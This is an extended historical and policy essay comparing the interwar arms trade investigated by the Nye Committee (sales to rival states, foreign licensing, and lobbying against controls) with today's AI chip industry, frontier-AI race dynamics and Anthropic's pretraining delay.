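Nanking asked again in February 1935, when it heard that Canton wanted twenty Boeing bombers. Mackay, an official in the State Department's Far Eastern division, told the Chinese minister that the department would not license military planes for Canton unless Nanking requested it. He then found that an application to send Canton ten armed Boeings had been on file since October, pending Nanking's request. Later that year Johnson, the American minister in China, relayed a claim by the Canton military that Nanking had agreed to ten armed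 Boeing fighters. These may or may not be the ten planes in Boeing's letters. Either way, Nanking could get Canton's orders for American military planes stopped, so it had less reason to match them with its own.

### Whether arms sales cause wars

The committee found that some companies had occasionally had the chance to deepen people's fears of their neighbours and had used it for profit. It thought it dangerous to leave companies with a selfish interest free to "goad and frighten nations into military activity". It had no evidence that arms makers alone had started wars, and it added that wars rarely have a single cause.

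Historians have mostly kept to the cautious version. Grant (2018), in *Between Depression and Disarmament*, judges that the general complaints about the interwar arms trade, such as bribery and the desire to keep factories busy, may be right, but that the specifics have been inaccurate or missing. Later research has not confirmed the claim, which the committee had passed on to European investigators, that Skoda's owners financed Hitler. Grant also quotes a letter of October 1918 in which Basil Zaharoff, Vickers's best-known salesman, predicted that the new states of Eastern Europe would arm as soon as they were free. Zaharoff proposed to sell them weapons by offering them their first public loan, out of which they would pay Vickers, rather than by frightening them.

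Statistical studies face a different difficulty. Governments buy arms when they expect a fight, so even if wars tend to follow arms purchases, the purchases may not have caused them. In *The build-up of coercive capacities* (2018), Pamp, Rudolph and colleagues tried to separate cause from effect using arms imports by 137 countries from 1949 to 2013. One of their methods relied on imports of weapons that are little use in a civil war. These imports reflect a government's general buying habits rather than its fear of rebels, so the part of its other arms imports that rises and falls with them is less likely to be a response to trouble at home. They concluded that arms imports do not by themselves cause civil war but significantly raise the risk where the conditions for one already exist. They found that in those countries the weapons failed to deter rebels and helped the conflict escalate.

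Other findings are mixed. Pamp and colleagues review a study by Suzuki that found no link between arms imports and civil or ethnic conflict in 100 states, and one by Craft that found more arms transfers when more wars were in progress but no relation to new wars. Craft and Smaldone (2002), in *The Arms Trade and the Incidence of Political Violence in Sub-Saharan Africa*, found that arms transfers predicted a higher probability of war. Gallea (2023), in *Weapons and war*, found the same by studying changes in African arms imports caused by changes in the exporting country's own involvement in conflicts. The importer has no control over that involvement, so it is harder to attribute his result to countries buying arms in response to local trouble.

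Most of this research concerns civil wars, where there is no neighbouring government to place a matching order. Durch, whom Pamp and colleagues also review, studied 106 developing countries from 1970 to 1995 and found that arms deliveries may have made wars between states easier but did not affect civil wars. This is weak support for the committee's sequence. The literature as a whole best supports the view that weapons seldom create a quarrel but can make an existing one more dangerous.

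A supplier's responsibility depends a good deal on whether it provoked an order or filled one that was coming anyway. The test is whether the buyer would have ordered the same goods at the same time if the supplier had sold nothing to its rival and kept quiet about the rival's plans. Peru would probably have bought submarines from somebody. Bolivia already wanted machine guns, but the warning about Paraguay could make it buy sooner and weaken its bargaining position. Nanking already wanted planes, and Boeing hoped the Canton sale would make it want them more. In all three cases the salesmen affected the timing and size of orders more than whether the buyers ordered at all.

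### Selling AI to governments

AI suppliers also sell to several governments at once. In February 2024 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a summit of governments in Dubai that every country should have its own AI infrastructure, built on its own data and culture. Nvidia markets this idea as "sovereign AI", and by August 2025 it expected more than $20 billion in sovereign AI revenue that financial year, more than double the previous year's. OpenAI started a programme for governments in May 2025. That month, during President Trump's tour of the Gulf, Nvidia agreed to supply Humain, a new AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's state investment fund. Two days later the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a giant data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi.

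Buyers and suppliers announced the deals themselves, so nobody had to carry the news from one capital to the other. But Saudi Arabia and the Emirates are competitors more than enemies, and both had national AI plans years before the deals. Suppliers pitch sovereign AI mainly by appealing to independence and national pride, so the South American navies' search for prestige is a closer parallel than the threat to Bolivia. Chips have been scarce enough that a seller could hint to a hesitant customer that its neighbour would get them first. No public inquiry seems to have examined the chip makers' correspondence with foreign governments, so outsiders don't know whether any seller does this.

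Suppliers who warn that a rival is about to win come closer to the committee's worst cases. While a $617 million naval bill was before Congress, the president of the Bath Iron Works, a Maine shipyard, asked a newspaper publisher to reprint a Japanese war scare. The New York Herald Tribune, which first ran the story, had already discredited its source. In November 2025 Huang told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race, then said hours later that China was "nanoseconds behind" America. His warning had more basis than the shipyard president's, since Chinese models were close. But he sells to both sides, and the warning served him both as a reason for America to build faster and as a reason to let Nvidia sell to China.

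Dario Amodei (2026) expresses a similar fear in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but argues for a different response. He writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and he wants Washington to maintain its export controls. Amodei runs Anthropic, which does not offer its models in China. His position costs the company little, because the controls mainly restrict chip makers and Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

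Chip sales to both countries could feed a race. H200s in China help Chinese developers close the gap, which alarms American laboratories and officials, who then order more of the newer chips that Nvidia cannot sell to China. The Vickers agent's boast about "more modern" equipment described much the same business. So far, though, Nvidia seems mostly to have met existing demand. In 2017, five years before the first broad chip controls, Beijing published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. American laboratories also spend much of their effort racing one another.

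Nvidia's influence may be greatest in that domestic race, where its position resembles the one Zaharoff wanted in Eastern Europe. In September 2025 it announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI built data centres using Nvidia systems, though the companies later scaled the plan down. When a supplier finances one competitor's order, the other competitors have a reason to order too.

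### How a race uses up caution

A laboratory that expects a rival to overtake it has less time to test a model before using or releasing it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) calculates how strong this pressure could be. In its mathematical model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of caution, s, between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus caution finishes first, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for a team as a disaster.

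Suppose that there are two teams, that they know each other's skill, and that the leader is ahead by d. The follower can win only by choosing a level of caution below s − d. Cutting corners like this would earn it almost s − d, while letting the leader win would earn it (1 − e) × s. It holds back as long as

(1 − e) × s ≥ s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d / e

The leader can therefore afford a caution of d / e and no more.

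| Lead d | Enmity e | Leader's caution s | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | 85% |

Halving the lead (d) raises the risk as much as doubling the enmity (e). A sale that helps the follower catch up lowers d, and a warning that the enemy is about to win raises e, so a supplier that sells to both sides can increase the risk in both ways. The paper also reports the surprising result that risks rise when teams know more about one another's capabilities. If that carries over to arms, the companies that kept Colombia and Peru informed about each other's purchases may have added to the danger even when they told the truth.

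The percentages are only illustrative, and the model assumes that caution is only a disadvantage. Amodei disputes that assumption. He says that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that when he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", but accepts that commercial pressure toward the bottom is real and that a leading company speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example leads others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better practices. He thinks this is not worth it, because he considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate.

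### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

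The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a much smaller effect on the wider race. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the group's modelling the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about a twentieth of the six weeks. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research and its competitors' work continue during the delay.

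Both numbers can be right, because six weeks is a real sacrifice for one company but hardly changes when somebody reaches a dangerous capability. The estimate also leaves out some of what Anthropic hoped to gain. Better security could keep a rival from stealing the model, which would protect the American lead, and better alignment would make the model safer whenever it arrived.

A commenter on the announcement asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would spend the time on later stages of training it had already planned. Another thought an employee would expose a fake. Nobody outside the company can settle this yet.

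Slowing every company would matter more. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, assuming the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. If it lasted throughout the period of fastest progress, Lifland expects it would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four.

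Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, defended Anthropic's refusal to stop unilaterally. He argued that if AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well when Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60 percent chance when a competitor does, stopping alone would lower the odds. This is the arms makers' replacement argument, except that the loss from stopping is in safety rather than profit, and it has the same weak point. Somebody sympathetic to the company guessed the 60 percent figure, treating competitors' speed as fixed, whereas Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic makes them go faster.

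### Whether trade restrains a rival

Selling to a rival could plausibly calm it. Norman Angell, a British writer, argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that trade and finance had linked the great powers so closely that even the winner of a war would be worse off. They went to war four years later, but Angell had called war futile, not impossible. By the same reasoning, a China that relied on American chips would have something to lose in a confrontation. It might also feel less rushed if it did not fear being shut out.

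The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that dependence restrains a state that expects the trade to continue, but can push a state toward war if it expects to lose the trade. Japan bought roughly four fifths of its oil from the United States until Washington froze Japanese assets in July 1941, which in practice ended the sales. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

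Chinese buyers have had little reason to expect steady trade. Washington stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and reversed itself in July, and the rules have kept changing since. In 2026 Beijing held back H200s that Washington had approved, which suggests it expects the supply to fail. Reliable supply might ease that fear, but it would also let Chinese laboratories train bigger models sooner, which would shorten the American lead and leave less time for caution. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

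Other ways of calming the race do not depend on sales. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping export controls, and he welcomed the White House's steps in September 2026 to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Lifland doubts this is enough, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince Beijing that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown in both countries. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have it resume as slowly as it could without losing.

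## How foreign licences and partnerships cut across national policy

A firm can strengthen a rival state without shipping it anything, by licensing a company there to make its goods. The Nye Committee found that the American munitions companies it investigated usually arranged their foreign business by giving a foreign company the right to make and sell their products in certain parts of the world. The partners agreed prices more or less firmly and occasionally shared profits, so that in effect "the world is partitioned by parties at interest".

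The committee also found that licences to embargoed countries, such as Germany, nullified the embargoes. Customs officers can block shipments, but they can't stop production at a licensed factory inside the embargoed country. In the earlier model, a licence raises the replacement share because the licensee can fill orders that the licensor's government later forbids. The licensor may still collect a royalty on those orders.

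### Electric Boat and Vickers

Electric Boat bought the inventor John Holland's submarine patents in 1899, and the next year it gave Vickers a 25-year licence to build from them. Vickers launched its first Holland boat in 1901 and had built forty by the end of 1907. The Evening Star reported that Electric Boat also had agreements with leading shipbuilders around the world, and senators heard that the countries included Germany and Japan.

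At its first hearing, in September 1934, the Nye Committee learned that Electric Boat had kept exclusive rights in American territory and Vickers in territory under the British flag. Electric Boat also received 3 percent of Vickers's profits for the use of its patents, according to *Armament Firms* (1934), a cable printed in the Wanganui Chronicle. Electric Boat at times refused to let the US government build its type of submarine in navy yards, so Vickers, a British firm, had rights that those American yards lacked.

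The British government knew little about the arrangement. When members of parliament asked about it that December, Sir Bolton Eyres Monsell, the minister in charge of the navy, called it an ordinary agreement between licensor and licensee. He said that the Admiralty was not a party to it, did not have to approve it and did not know its exact current terms (Hansard, 1934). He disputed one member's estimate that the royalties came to £28,467 a boat, dividing the reported total of £444,000 by the 167 submarines that Vickers had built to get about £2,650.

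The partnership also affected what each navy knew. In January 1933 Sir Charles Craven of Vickers told Electric Boat that the Admiralty had promised his firm the submarine *Clyde*, and suggested keeping the news from the US Navy Department until he had a proper contract. Lord Marley read the letter to the House of Lords in 1935 (Hansard, *Arms Inquiry*). Monsell answered that the Admiralty had announced the *Clyde* in its building programme 11 months earlier, so the secret was small. Still, a foreign partner was asking a US Navy supplier to withhold information from the navy.

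The Nye Committee found that German submarines using Electric Boat's patents had destroyed American ships and killed Americans in the First World War. According to the Chronicle's cable, the Germans got the designs from an Austrian firm that held an Electric Boat licence. After the war, Electric Boat claimed $17 million from Germany for patent infringement and collected $125,000, less than 1 percent of the claim.

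It is hard to say how much Electric Boat's patents contributed to Krupp's submarines, since Krupp had been building submarines to other designs for years before the war. Licensing had also given the Royal Navy its first submarines, and Britain later became America's ally. But when Electric Boat signed its early agreements, nobody knew which licensees would end up on which side.

### Du Pont, Nobel and the German powder makers

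Du Pont, the American explosives maker, had a similar relationship with the British company Nobel, which became part of Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in 1926. The fullest account comes from an antitrust suit that the American government filed in 1944. *United States v. Imperial Chemical Industries*, the 1951 judgment of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, traces the companies' agreements back to the 1890s.

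| Year | Parties | Main terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1897 | American makers, Nobel and Cologne powder makers | Separate territories for high explosives, a common fund for shared territory and price floors for military powder |
| 1907 | Du Pont, Nobel and the Cologne makers | Exchange of patents and secret processes within much the same territories, with profit sharing |
| 1914 | Du Pont and Nobel | A similar exchange without the profit sharing, in an unsigned draft that both followed during the war |
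| 1920 | Du Pont and Nobel | The same kind of exchange in a signed agreement |
| 1925 | Du Pont and Nobel | A split of the European market in military explosives |
| 1926 | Du Pont and ICI | An exchange without military explosives, which left Germany and several nearby countries to the German makers |

The 1897 agreement raised the price of defence. If the US government asked the European makers for military powder, they had to find out the American makers' price and could not go below it. The American makers had to do the same for the Europeans when other governments asked them for powder.

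The payment terms of the 1907 agreement, which looked like an exchange of technology, removed the reason to compete. Each side was to pay half of the growth in its profits since 1906 to the other, after an allowance for new capital. If du Pont took $1 million of profit from its partners while both sides' profits were growing, it would owe them $500,000 more and they would owe it $500,000 less, so du Pont would gain nothing.

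Each party also promised to disclose its secret processes, including those for military powder, and to lend the chemists and engineers needed to use them. The Cologne makers were parties until 1913, so Du Pont was under contract to share its secrets with a German powder maker until a year before the First World War.

In 1923 du Pont and Nobel fell out over a new military powder that du Pont was selling in Europe. Du Pont was selling it there partly because American Army officers were pressing the company to keep its works and skilled staff busy. Nobel objected that an active sales campaign in Europe broke the spirit of their understanding. A du Pont vice-president replied that the company had sold military powder there several times before without protest from Nobel. Sir Harry McGowan, then a Nobel executive and later ICI's chairman, described the companies' 1920 agreement as "a camouflage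 to cover all relationships between the two companies". Du Pont's general counsel suggested that the markets Germany had lost were "spoils" for the wartime allies. The companies settled in 1925, with du Pont taking priority in one kind of powder and Nobel taking priority in another kind and in TNT.

A company could also pass an order blocked by an embargo to a foreign partner. During the Chaco war, the American embargo stopped du Pont from filling a small order that included 4,409 pounds of TNT. Its agent in South America, N. E. Bates Jr., told ICI it was welcome to the order, since Britain had no embargo. Time's *The Congress Men of Arms* reported that Irénée du Pont, slightly embarrassed, guessed that Bates "had made a bust".

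### German rearmament and the Japanese process

The Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from making, importing or exporting arms. The Nye Committee found that German companies first broke the ban on military powder in 1924, and that Nobel and du Pont both knew. Nobody told the State Department. Du Pont's officials explained that the violation had been allowed because the British and German chemical companies had close commercial relations.

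The court's account of those years helps explain the silence. Between 1924 and 1926 du Pont and Nobel were in talks with a group of German companies led by the explosives maker Dynamit AG. In 1926 ICI and Dynamit AG agreed to exchange patents and stay out of each other's territories. A complaint about German powder in 1924 would have been against a prospective partner. It might not have changed much, because Allied inspectors stayed in Germany until early 1927 and found breaches themselves. But du Pont's representatives recognised that leaving the violation unchecked would make any later disarmament treaty improbable or unworkable.

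In the committee's Japanese case, an American company sold a process for making munitions more cheaply, to be used in Japan. The sale took place in 1932, just after Henry Stimson, the Secretary of State, had expressed American disapproval of Japan's military action in Manchuria. Several aviation companies also licensed Japan to use their products in Manchuria. The committee concluded that recognition by munitions companies might matter far more than diplomatic recognition.

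Du Pont had been selling explosives machinery and military equipment to Japan since 1923 with the express approval of the War and Navy Departments, according to the New Zealand Herald's *War Material Sales* (1934). Officers thought the trade useful because it kept them informed about what Japan was doing. It isn't clear that this approval covered the 1932 process, but a company that wanted to sell could cite the military departments' policy instead of the State Department's.

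### Why licensed knowledge is harder to control

A government that changes its mind about arms shipments can stop the next one, and the weapons already delivered wear out and use up ammunition, but a foreign licensee keeps what it has learned and can improve on it.

A sale is easier to undo than a transfer of designs. Electric Boat had no way to take back its submarine designs, but du Pont was able to get out of two contracts with Germany. In February 1933 du Pont signed a contract to supply munitions secretly to Germany through a former wartime spy. When somebody remembered the Versailles treaty, the company cancelled the contract and signed another that required American approval for any shipment. It later bought back the second contract for $25,000.

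Knowledge also spreads without a formal arms deal. The US Department of Justice (1945) quoted AFA, a German battery maker, on how it had prepared for Hitler's navy. AFA said its foreign connections had kept it up to date in submarine batteries despite the Treaty of Versailles, so it could supply modern ones as soon as the new submarines needed them. AFA was boasting of its usefulness to the regime, but it had little reason to invent foreign help.

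The firm then wants to protect the partnership, because it depends on the partner's success for royalties and on its goodwill for continued access to patents. Du Pont's general counsel thought the company had no legal obligation to stay out of Nobel's markets, but he still wanted to avoid "unfriendly acts" because the two companies were partners in Canada, Chile and the car industry.

### The companies' defence and the British royal commission

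Du Pont told the court that it had joined these agreements for the technology, and that the territories it gave up were hard to sell in anyway. The partners did exchange knowledge, but Judge Ryan found that they could have done so without dividing the world between them. Until 1934 a company that licensed an invention also agreed not to use it in its partner's territory, which was unnecessary for protecting its own technology. Ryan concluded that the agreements were largely a disguise for an illegal division of markets. His ruling concerned competition, so he did not decide whether the agreements had harmed national security.

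The British government had reason to look into the same companies, ICI and du Pont, but was slow to do so. In December 1934 a minister answering for the War Office said it knew of no agreement between them on munitions sales (Hansard 1934). The companies had made their 1925 division of the European market public in 1926.

The Royal Commission on the Private Manufacture of and Trading in Arms followed in 1935, under a retired judge, Sir John Eldon Bankes. It could not compel witnesses or take evidence on oath, according to Arming All Sides' *The Arms Trade on Trial* (2014), a campaign group's history. Much of its best material on scandals came from letters that the Nye Committee had seized.

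ICI argued that arms were a minor part of its business. The Otago Daily Times's *Trade in Arms* (1936) reported that military products had made up 1.8 percent of ICI's sales over five years, and foreign military sales 0.9 percent. The company also stressed how readily it could convert its fertiliser, mining-explosive and sporting-powder plants to war production. That helped its case at home, but a foreign licensee could have converted a plant built with the same knowledge just as readily. McGowan said, "I have no objection to selling to both sides," and admitted selling chemicals to both Japan and China while they were fighting.

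The Evening Post's *Arms Inquiry* (1936) reported that Vickers flatly denied belonging to an international armaments ring or controlling any foreign company through agreements. The second denial was consistent with everything the American senators had found about submarines, because Vickers was the licensee in those agreements and paid the royalties.

Sir Maurice Hankey, the Cabinet Secretary, defended the private firms by arguing that selling arms to potential enemies helped a country understand the weapons it might later face, much as the American officers had argued about Japan. On the other side, McKinnon Wood, who had spent twenty years on research and development for the air force, was convinced that private firms sold designs to foreign governments. J. A. Spender, one of the commissioners, later wrote that hearing the defence made him take the scandals more seriously.

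The commission's report is weak evidence about licences either way, because it declined to investigate the alleged abuses in detail. Two members spent a few hours with Vickers's files, and no other company had to open its files. Even so, the two found that Vickers had connived at the offer of a £50,000 bribe to a foreign head of state. Philip Noel-Baker, a Labour politician who wanted to abolish private arms manufacture, gave this account in parliament (Hansard, 1937). The commission wanted more state control but rejected nationalisation. Most of its proposals concerned domestic manufacture (The Spectator, *The State and the Arms Industry*, 1936), and the government accepted few of them.

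### Licensed designs and partners in AI chips

American export law now covers knowledge as well as goods. A company may need a BIS licence to send a controlled design abroad or to show it to a foreign engineer in the United States. Lawyers call the second case a deemed export. These rules would probably have applied to the sale of the munitions process to Japan. They do less to restrict knowledge that nobody thought to control when it was transferred.

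AMD's Chinese joint ventures are the best-documented parallel. In 2016 AMD licensed its server processor design to ventures with Tianjin Haiguang for about $293 million plus royalties. The ventures made processors for the Chinese market under the name Hygon. In June 2019 the Commerce Department put the Chinese partner and Hygon on its Entity List, which bars American firms from supplying listed organisations without a licence. AMD stopped helping the ventures and said it would license no newer designs, but Hygon went on making and improving processors. As with Electric Boat, the government could not recover the design by ending the partnership.

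AMD's defence also resembles du Pont's. AMD said it had briefed the Defense and Commerce Departments before the deal, that nobody had objected, and that better processors were already on sale. The comparison has limits, since the deal covered general-purpose processors rather than AI chips, and there is no sign that AMD and its partner fixed prices or divided the rest of the world between them.

The British company Arm licenses processor designs to much of the chip industry. Huawei said in 2019 that it held a permanent licence to one generation of Arm's technology, and it has used that technology in the control processors of its Ascend AI chips. Huawei designed the parts that do the AI arithmetic itself. Arm also sold 51 percent of its Chinese subsidiary to local investors in 2018. When the board tried to dismiss the subsidiary's chief executive, Allen Wu, in 2020, he refused to leave and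 stayed for almost two years. The munitions companies seldom mentioned the risk of losing control of a partner in their letters.

Chip manufacturing partnerships resemble arms licensing mostly in form. Nvidia and AMD send their designs to TSMC, but Taiwan is not a rival of the United States, and TSMC gets no right to sell the chips itself. TSMC's own position was closer to that of the arms makers, because it openly made chips for Huawei, one of its largest customers, until American rules ended that business in September 2020.

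Shared software such as Nvidia's CUDA, which programmers use to run work on its chips, gives Chinese developers skills that are worth most on Nvidia hardware, so it tends to keep customers rather than create competitors. PyTorch, a free toolkit for building AI models, began at Meta and helps Huawei more. In 2023 Huawei joined the foundation that runs PyTorch, and developers can now use the toolkit on Huawei's Ascend chips. PyTorch involves no royalties or division of markets and, as with published model weights, no licence that can be withdrawn.

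Nvidia and AMD employ engineers in China, and Nvidia had roughly 4,000 staff there by the end of 2024. When newspapers reported in 2025 that Nvidia planned a new research centre in Shanghai, the company said it was not sending chip designs to China to be modified. There is no public evidence that controlled designs have leaked through these offices, but there is stronger evidence of technical help. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said Nvidia's own documents showed its staff helping DeepSeek to train models more efficiently. He accused DeepSeek of later supporting the Chinese military but acknowledged that there was no public sign of this when Nvidia helped.

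Support engineers can also learn things a government would want to know, such as that a customer is working for an army or training a dangerous system with little testing. American rules forbid a supplier to go ahead with a sale it knows will serve a banned military use, but do not generally require it to report what it learns about a customer. A supplier that learned such things would have much the same reason to keep quiet as du Pont had in 1924.

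## How suppliers lobby against limits on their trade

Du Pont kept quiet about German powder in 1924, and munitions companies also worked to stop governments from limiting their trade. The Nye Committee found no record of any munitions company supporting a proposal to limit arms, and it had evidence that some companies had opposed almost every such proposal. Most of the proposals also had other opponents, so it is hard to show that the companies defeated them.

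### The Geneva arms convention of 1925

In 1925 governments met in Geneva to draft a convention on the international arms trade, based on export licences and published trade figures. The campaign against control had begun a year earlier. Colt's licensee in Belgium wrote that it was in the industry's general interest to prevent any plan that all the arms-making countries could accept, and proposed "lengthening the controversies" to wear out the bodies working on the question.

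American companies had better access. They knew the names of the American military delegates several weeks before the public did, and one delegate told them he thought a licensing system undesirable, though the committee considered licensing indispensable to any control. Before the conference, the Commerce Department held a meeting where officials went carefully through the manufacturers' objections and drew up reservations to the draft. Du Pont's representatives attended, and the company objected to publicity.

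According to State Department documents that the committee left out of its record, the American delegation weakened the draft in two important ways. Du Pont's representatives later said that manufacturers would face a few inconveniences in their export trade, but "in the main" nothing that would materially hamper them.

This is one of the committee's stronger cases, because the committee can trace the companies' objections to the officials and then to the delegation. But the American government had its own reasons to want a weaker text. It had already declined to ratify an arms convention signed at Saint-Germain in 1919, partly because it did not want to answer to the League of Nations. Countries that bought their arms abroad also disliked the publication of trade figures, which would reveal their purchases while the producing countries' output stayed secret.

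The convention never came into force because too few governments ratified it. The US Senate did not approve it until 1935. Du Pont had no major objection to the final text, so the companies probably had little to do with the lack of ratifications.

### William Shearer at the naval conference of 1927

In 1927 the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva to limit cruisers and smaller warships. Three American shipbuilding companies paid a publicist, William B. Shearer, to attend. He gave reporters figures and arguments against the British position and cultivated American naval officers. The Navy did not deny to the Nye Committee that he had confidential Navy Department documents at the time. The companies had just received $53.7 million in cruiser orders, and the committee thought a successful conference would have cut those orders materially.

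The conference broke up in August 1927 without an agreement, and Shearer claimed the credit. The public learned of his role in 1929, when he sued the companies for about $258,000 he said they owed him, on top of the roughly $51,000 they had already paid. Executives told a Senate subcommittee they had sent him only as an observer. That is hard to believe, because they kept paying him into 1929, though by then he had also campaigned for new cruiser and merchant-shipping bills.

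The lawsuit also gave Shearer a financial reason to exaggerate his influence, and the delegations had serious disagreements without him. Britain wanted about seventy cruisers, many of them light, to protect its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer, larger ships with heavier guns. Both delegations relied heavily on naval officers, who were poorly suited to making compromises. The same three powers agreed on cruisers in London in 1930, after President Hoover and the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, had narrowed their differences. Shearer may have made American newspaper readers less willing to accept a compromise, but nothing shows that he caused the breakdown.

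### The embargo proposals of 1928 to 1933

In 1928 Representative Theodore Burton of Ohio, who had led the American delegation at the 1925 conference, proposed an arms embargo. The manufacturers consulted allied groups such as the Sporting Arms and Ammunition Manufacturers' Institute, a trade association, and decided that they did not need to be prominent in the opposition themselves. Makers of hunting rifles presumably attracted more sympathy than makers of machine guns when they objected.

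In 1932 Representative Hamilton Fish proposed an international agreement to renounce arms exports, and du Pont's representatives helped line up the War and Navy Departments against it. When President Hoover supported an embargo that winter, a du Pont representative wrote that he saw no reason for alarm about the president and the "cooky pushers" in the State Department. The Senate passed the measure without opposition, but Senator Hiram Bingham of Connecticut then had it reconsidered, which killed it. The munitions companies and their organisation, the Army Ordnance Association, thanked him.

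Bingham's motion clearly changed the result, but it isn't certain that the companies persuaded him to make it. He represented Connecticut, home to Colt, Winchester and a large aircraft-engine industry, so he may have needed no persuading. He had also lost his seat the previous November and had only weeks left in office. The War Department had its own motive, since it wanted exports to keep private arms plants busy between wars.

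The proposal came back under President Roosevelt in the spring of 1933 and passed the House, but it stalled after Senator Hiram Johnson of California insisted that any embargo apply to every side in a war. Johnson was an isolationist who had no sympathy for the arms makers. A year later, when the administration and Congress agreed to stop arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, the companies could not prevent it. The companies seem to have been most useful to officials who already wanted to do nothing, and the committee's findings contain no clear case in which they stopped a measure that the whole government supported.

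### Toshiba's campaign in Washington, 1987–88

The effect of Toshiba's lobbying is easier to judge, because Congress proposed a specific penalty and later adopted a much milder one. In the spring of 1987 Americans learned that Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary half-owned by the Japanese electronics group, had illegally sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. On 30 June the Senate voted 92 to 5 to bar the whole group's products from the United States for at least two years. The next day Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and several members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol.

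Toshiba published apologies in dozens of American newspapers and hired law firms and lobbyists, including former senior officials. It argued that the parent company had not known of the sale. It also encouraged others to object, and American computer and electronics companies that used its parts told Congress that a ban would hurt them. Workers at its American plants wrote to their representatives. Estimates of the campaign's cost start at several million dollars, and some critics later gave much higher figures.

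The trade act that Congress passed in August 1988 banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years. Its parent company, Toshiba, was barred only from selling to the US government for the same period, with exceptions for defence needs. Toshiba could still sell televisions, laptops and chips to other customers, a business worth billions of dollars a year.

Some of this would have happened anyway. The Reagan administration opposed a broad ban because it wanted Japan's cooperation on export controls, and Japan had tightened its own law in 1987. The 92–5 vote, taken in the first weeks of the scandal, was also partly a display of anger, and legislators could expect a later conference to soften the measure. Still, Toshiba's influence is more plausible than Shearer's, because American customers had an interest in its parts and the company organised them.

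### Nvidia's spending

Nvidia came late to lobbying in Washington. *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips* (Goldman, 2025) cites OpenSecrets, a group that tracks political money, on the company's lobbying in 2022 and 2023. *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* (Pritchard, 2026) gives the 2025 figure. The company's official filing (NVIDIA, 2026) covers the first quarter of 2026, and *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (The Next Web, 2026) covers the second.

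| Period | Nvidia's federal lobbying |
| --- | --- |
| 2022 | $90,000 |
| 2023 | $500,000 |
| 2024 | about $640,000 |
| 2025 | $4.97 million |
| 2026, first quarter | $1.29 million |
| 2026, second quarter | $1.25 million |

The figures from 2025 onward cover lobbying by Nvidia's own staff and leave out most of what it spends through others. Nvidia's spending peaked at $1.9 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Legis1, a service that tracks lobbying disclosures. It also employed at least three outside firms. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) put the combined spending of Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic at about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 22 percent from the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but The Next Web's figures for the three companies total $4.4 million. Fees to outside firms probably explain most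 of the difference.

Lobbying through trade associations is even harder to trace. Goldman notes that Nvidia had often preferred to work through them rather than take positions itself. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped direct lobbying at the Semiconductor Industry Association as part of a push of nearly $10.5 million to protect sales to China. Pritchard could not find $3.7 million of that total in the public filings. A shareholder resolution published by ICCR, a coalition of investors, pressed Nvidia to disclose more and pointed out that Intel, Qualcomm and other peers already publish their payments to trade associations for lobbying. Arms makers had a similar arrangement in 1928, when they let the sporting-gun institute go first.

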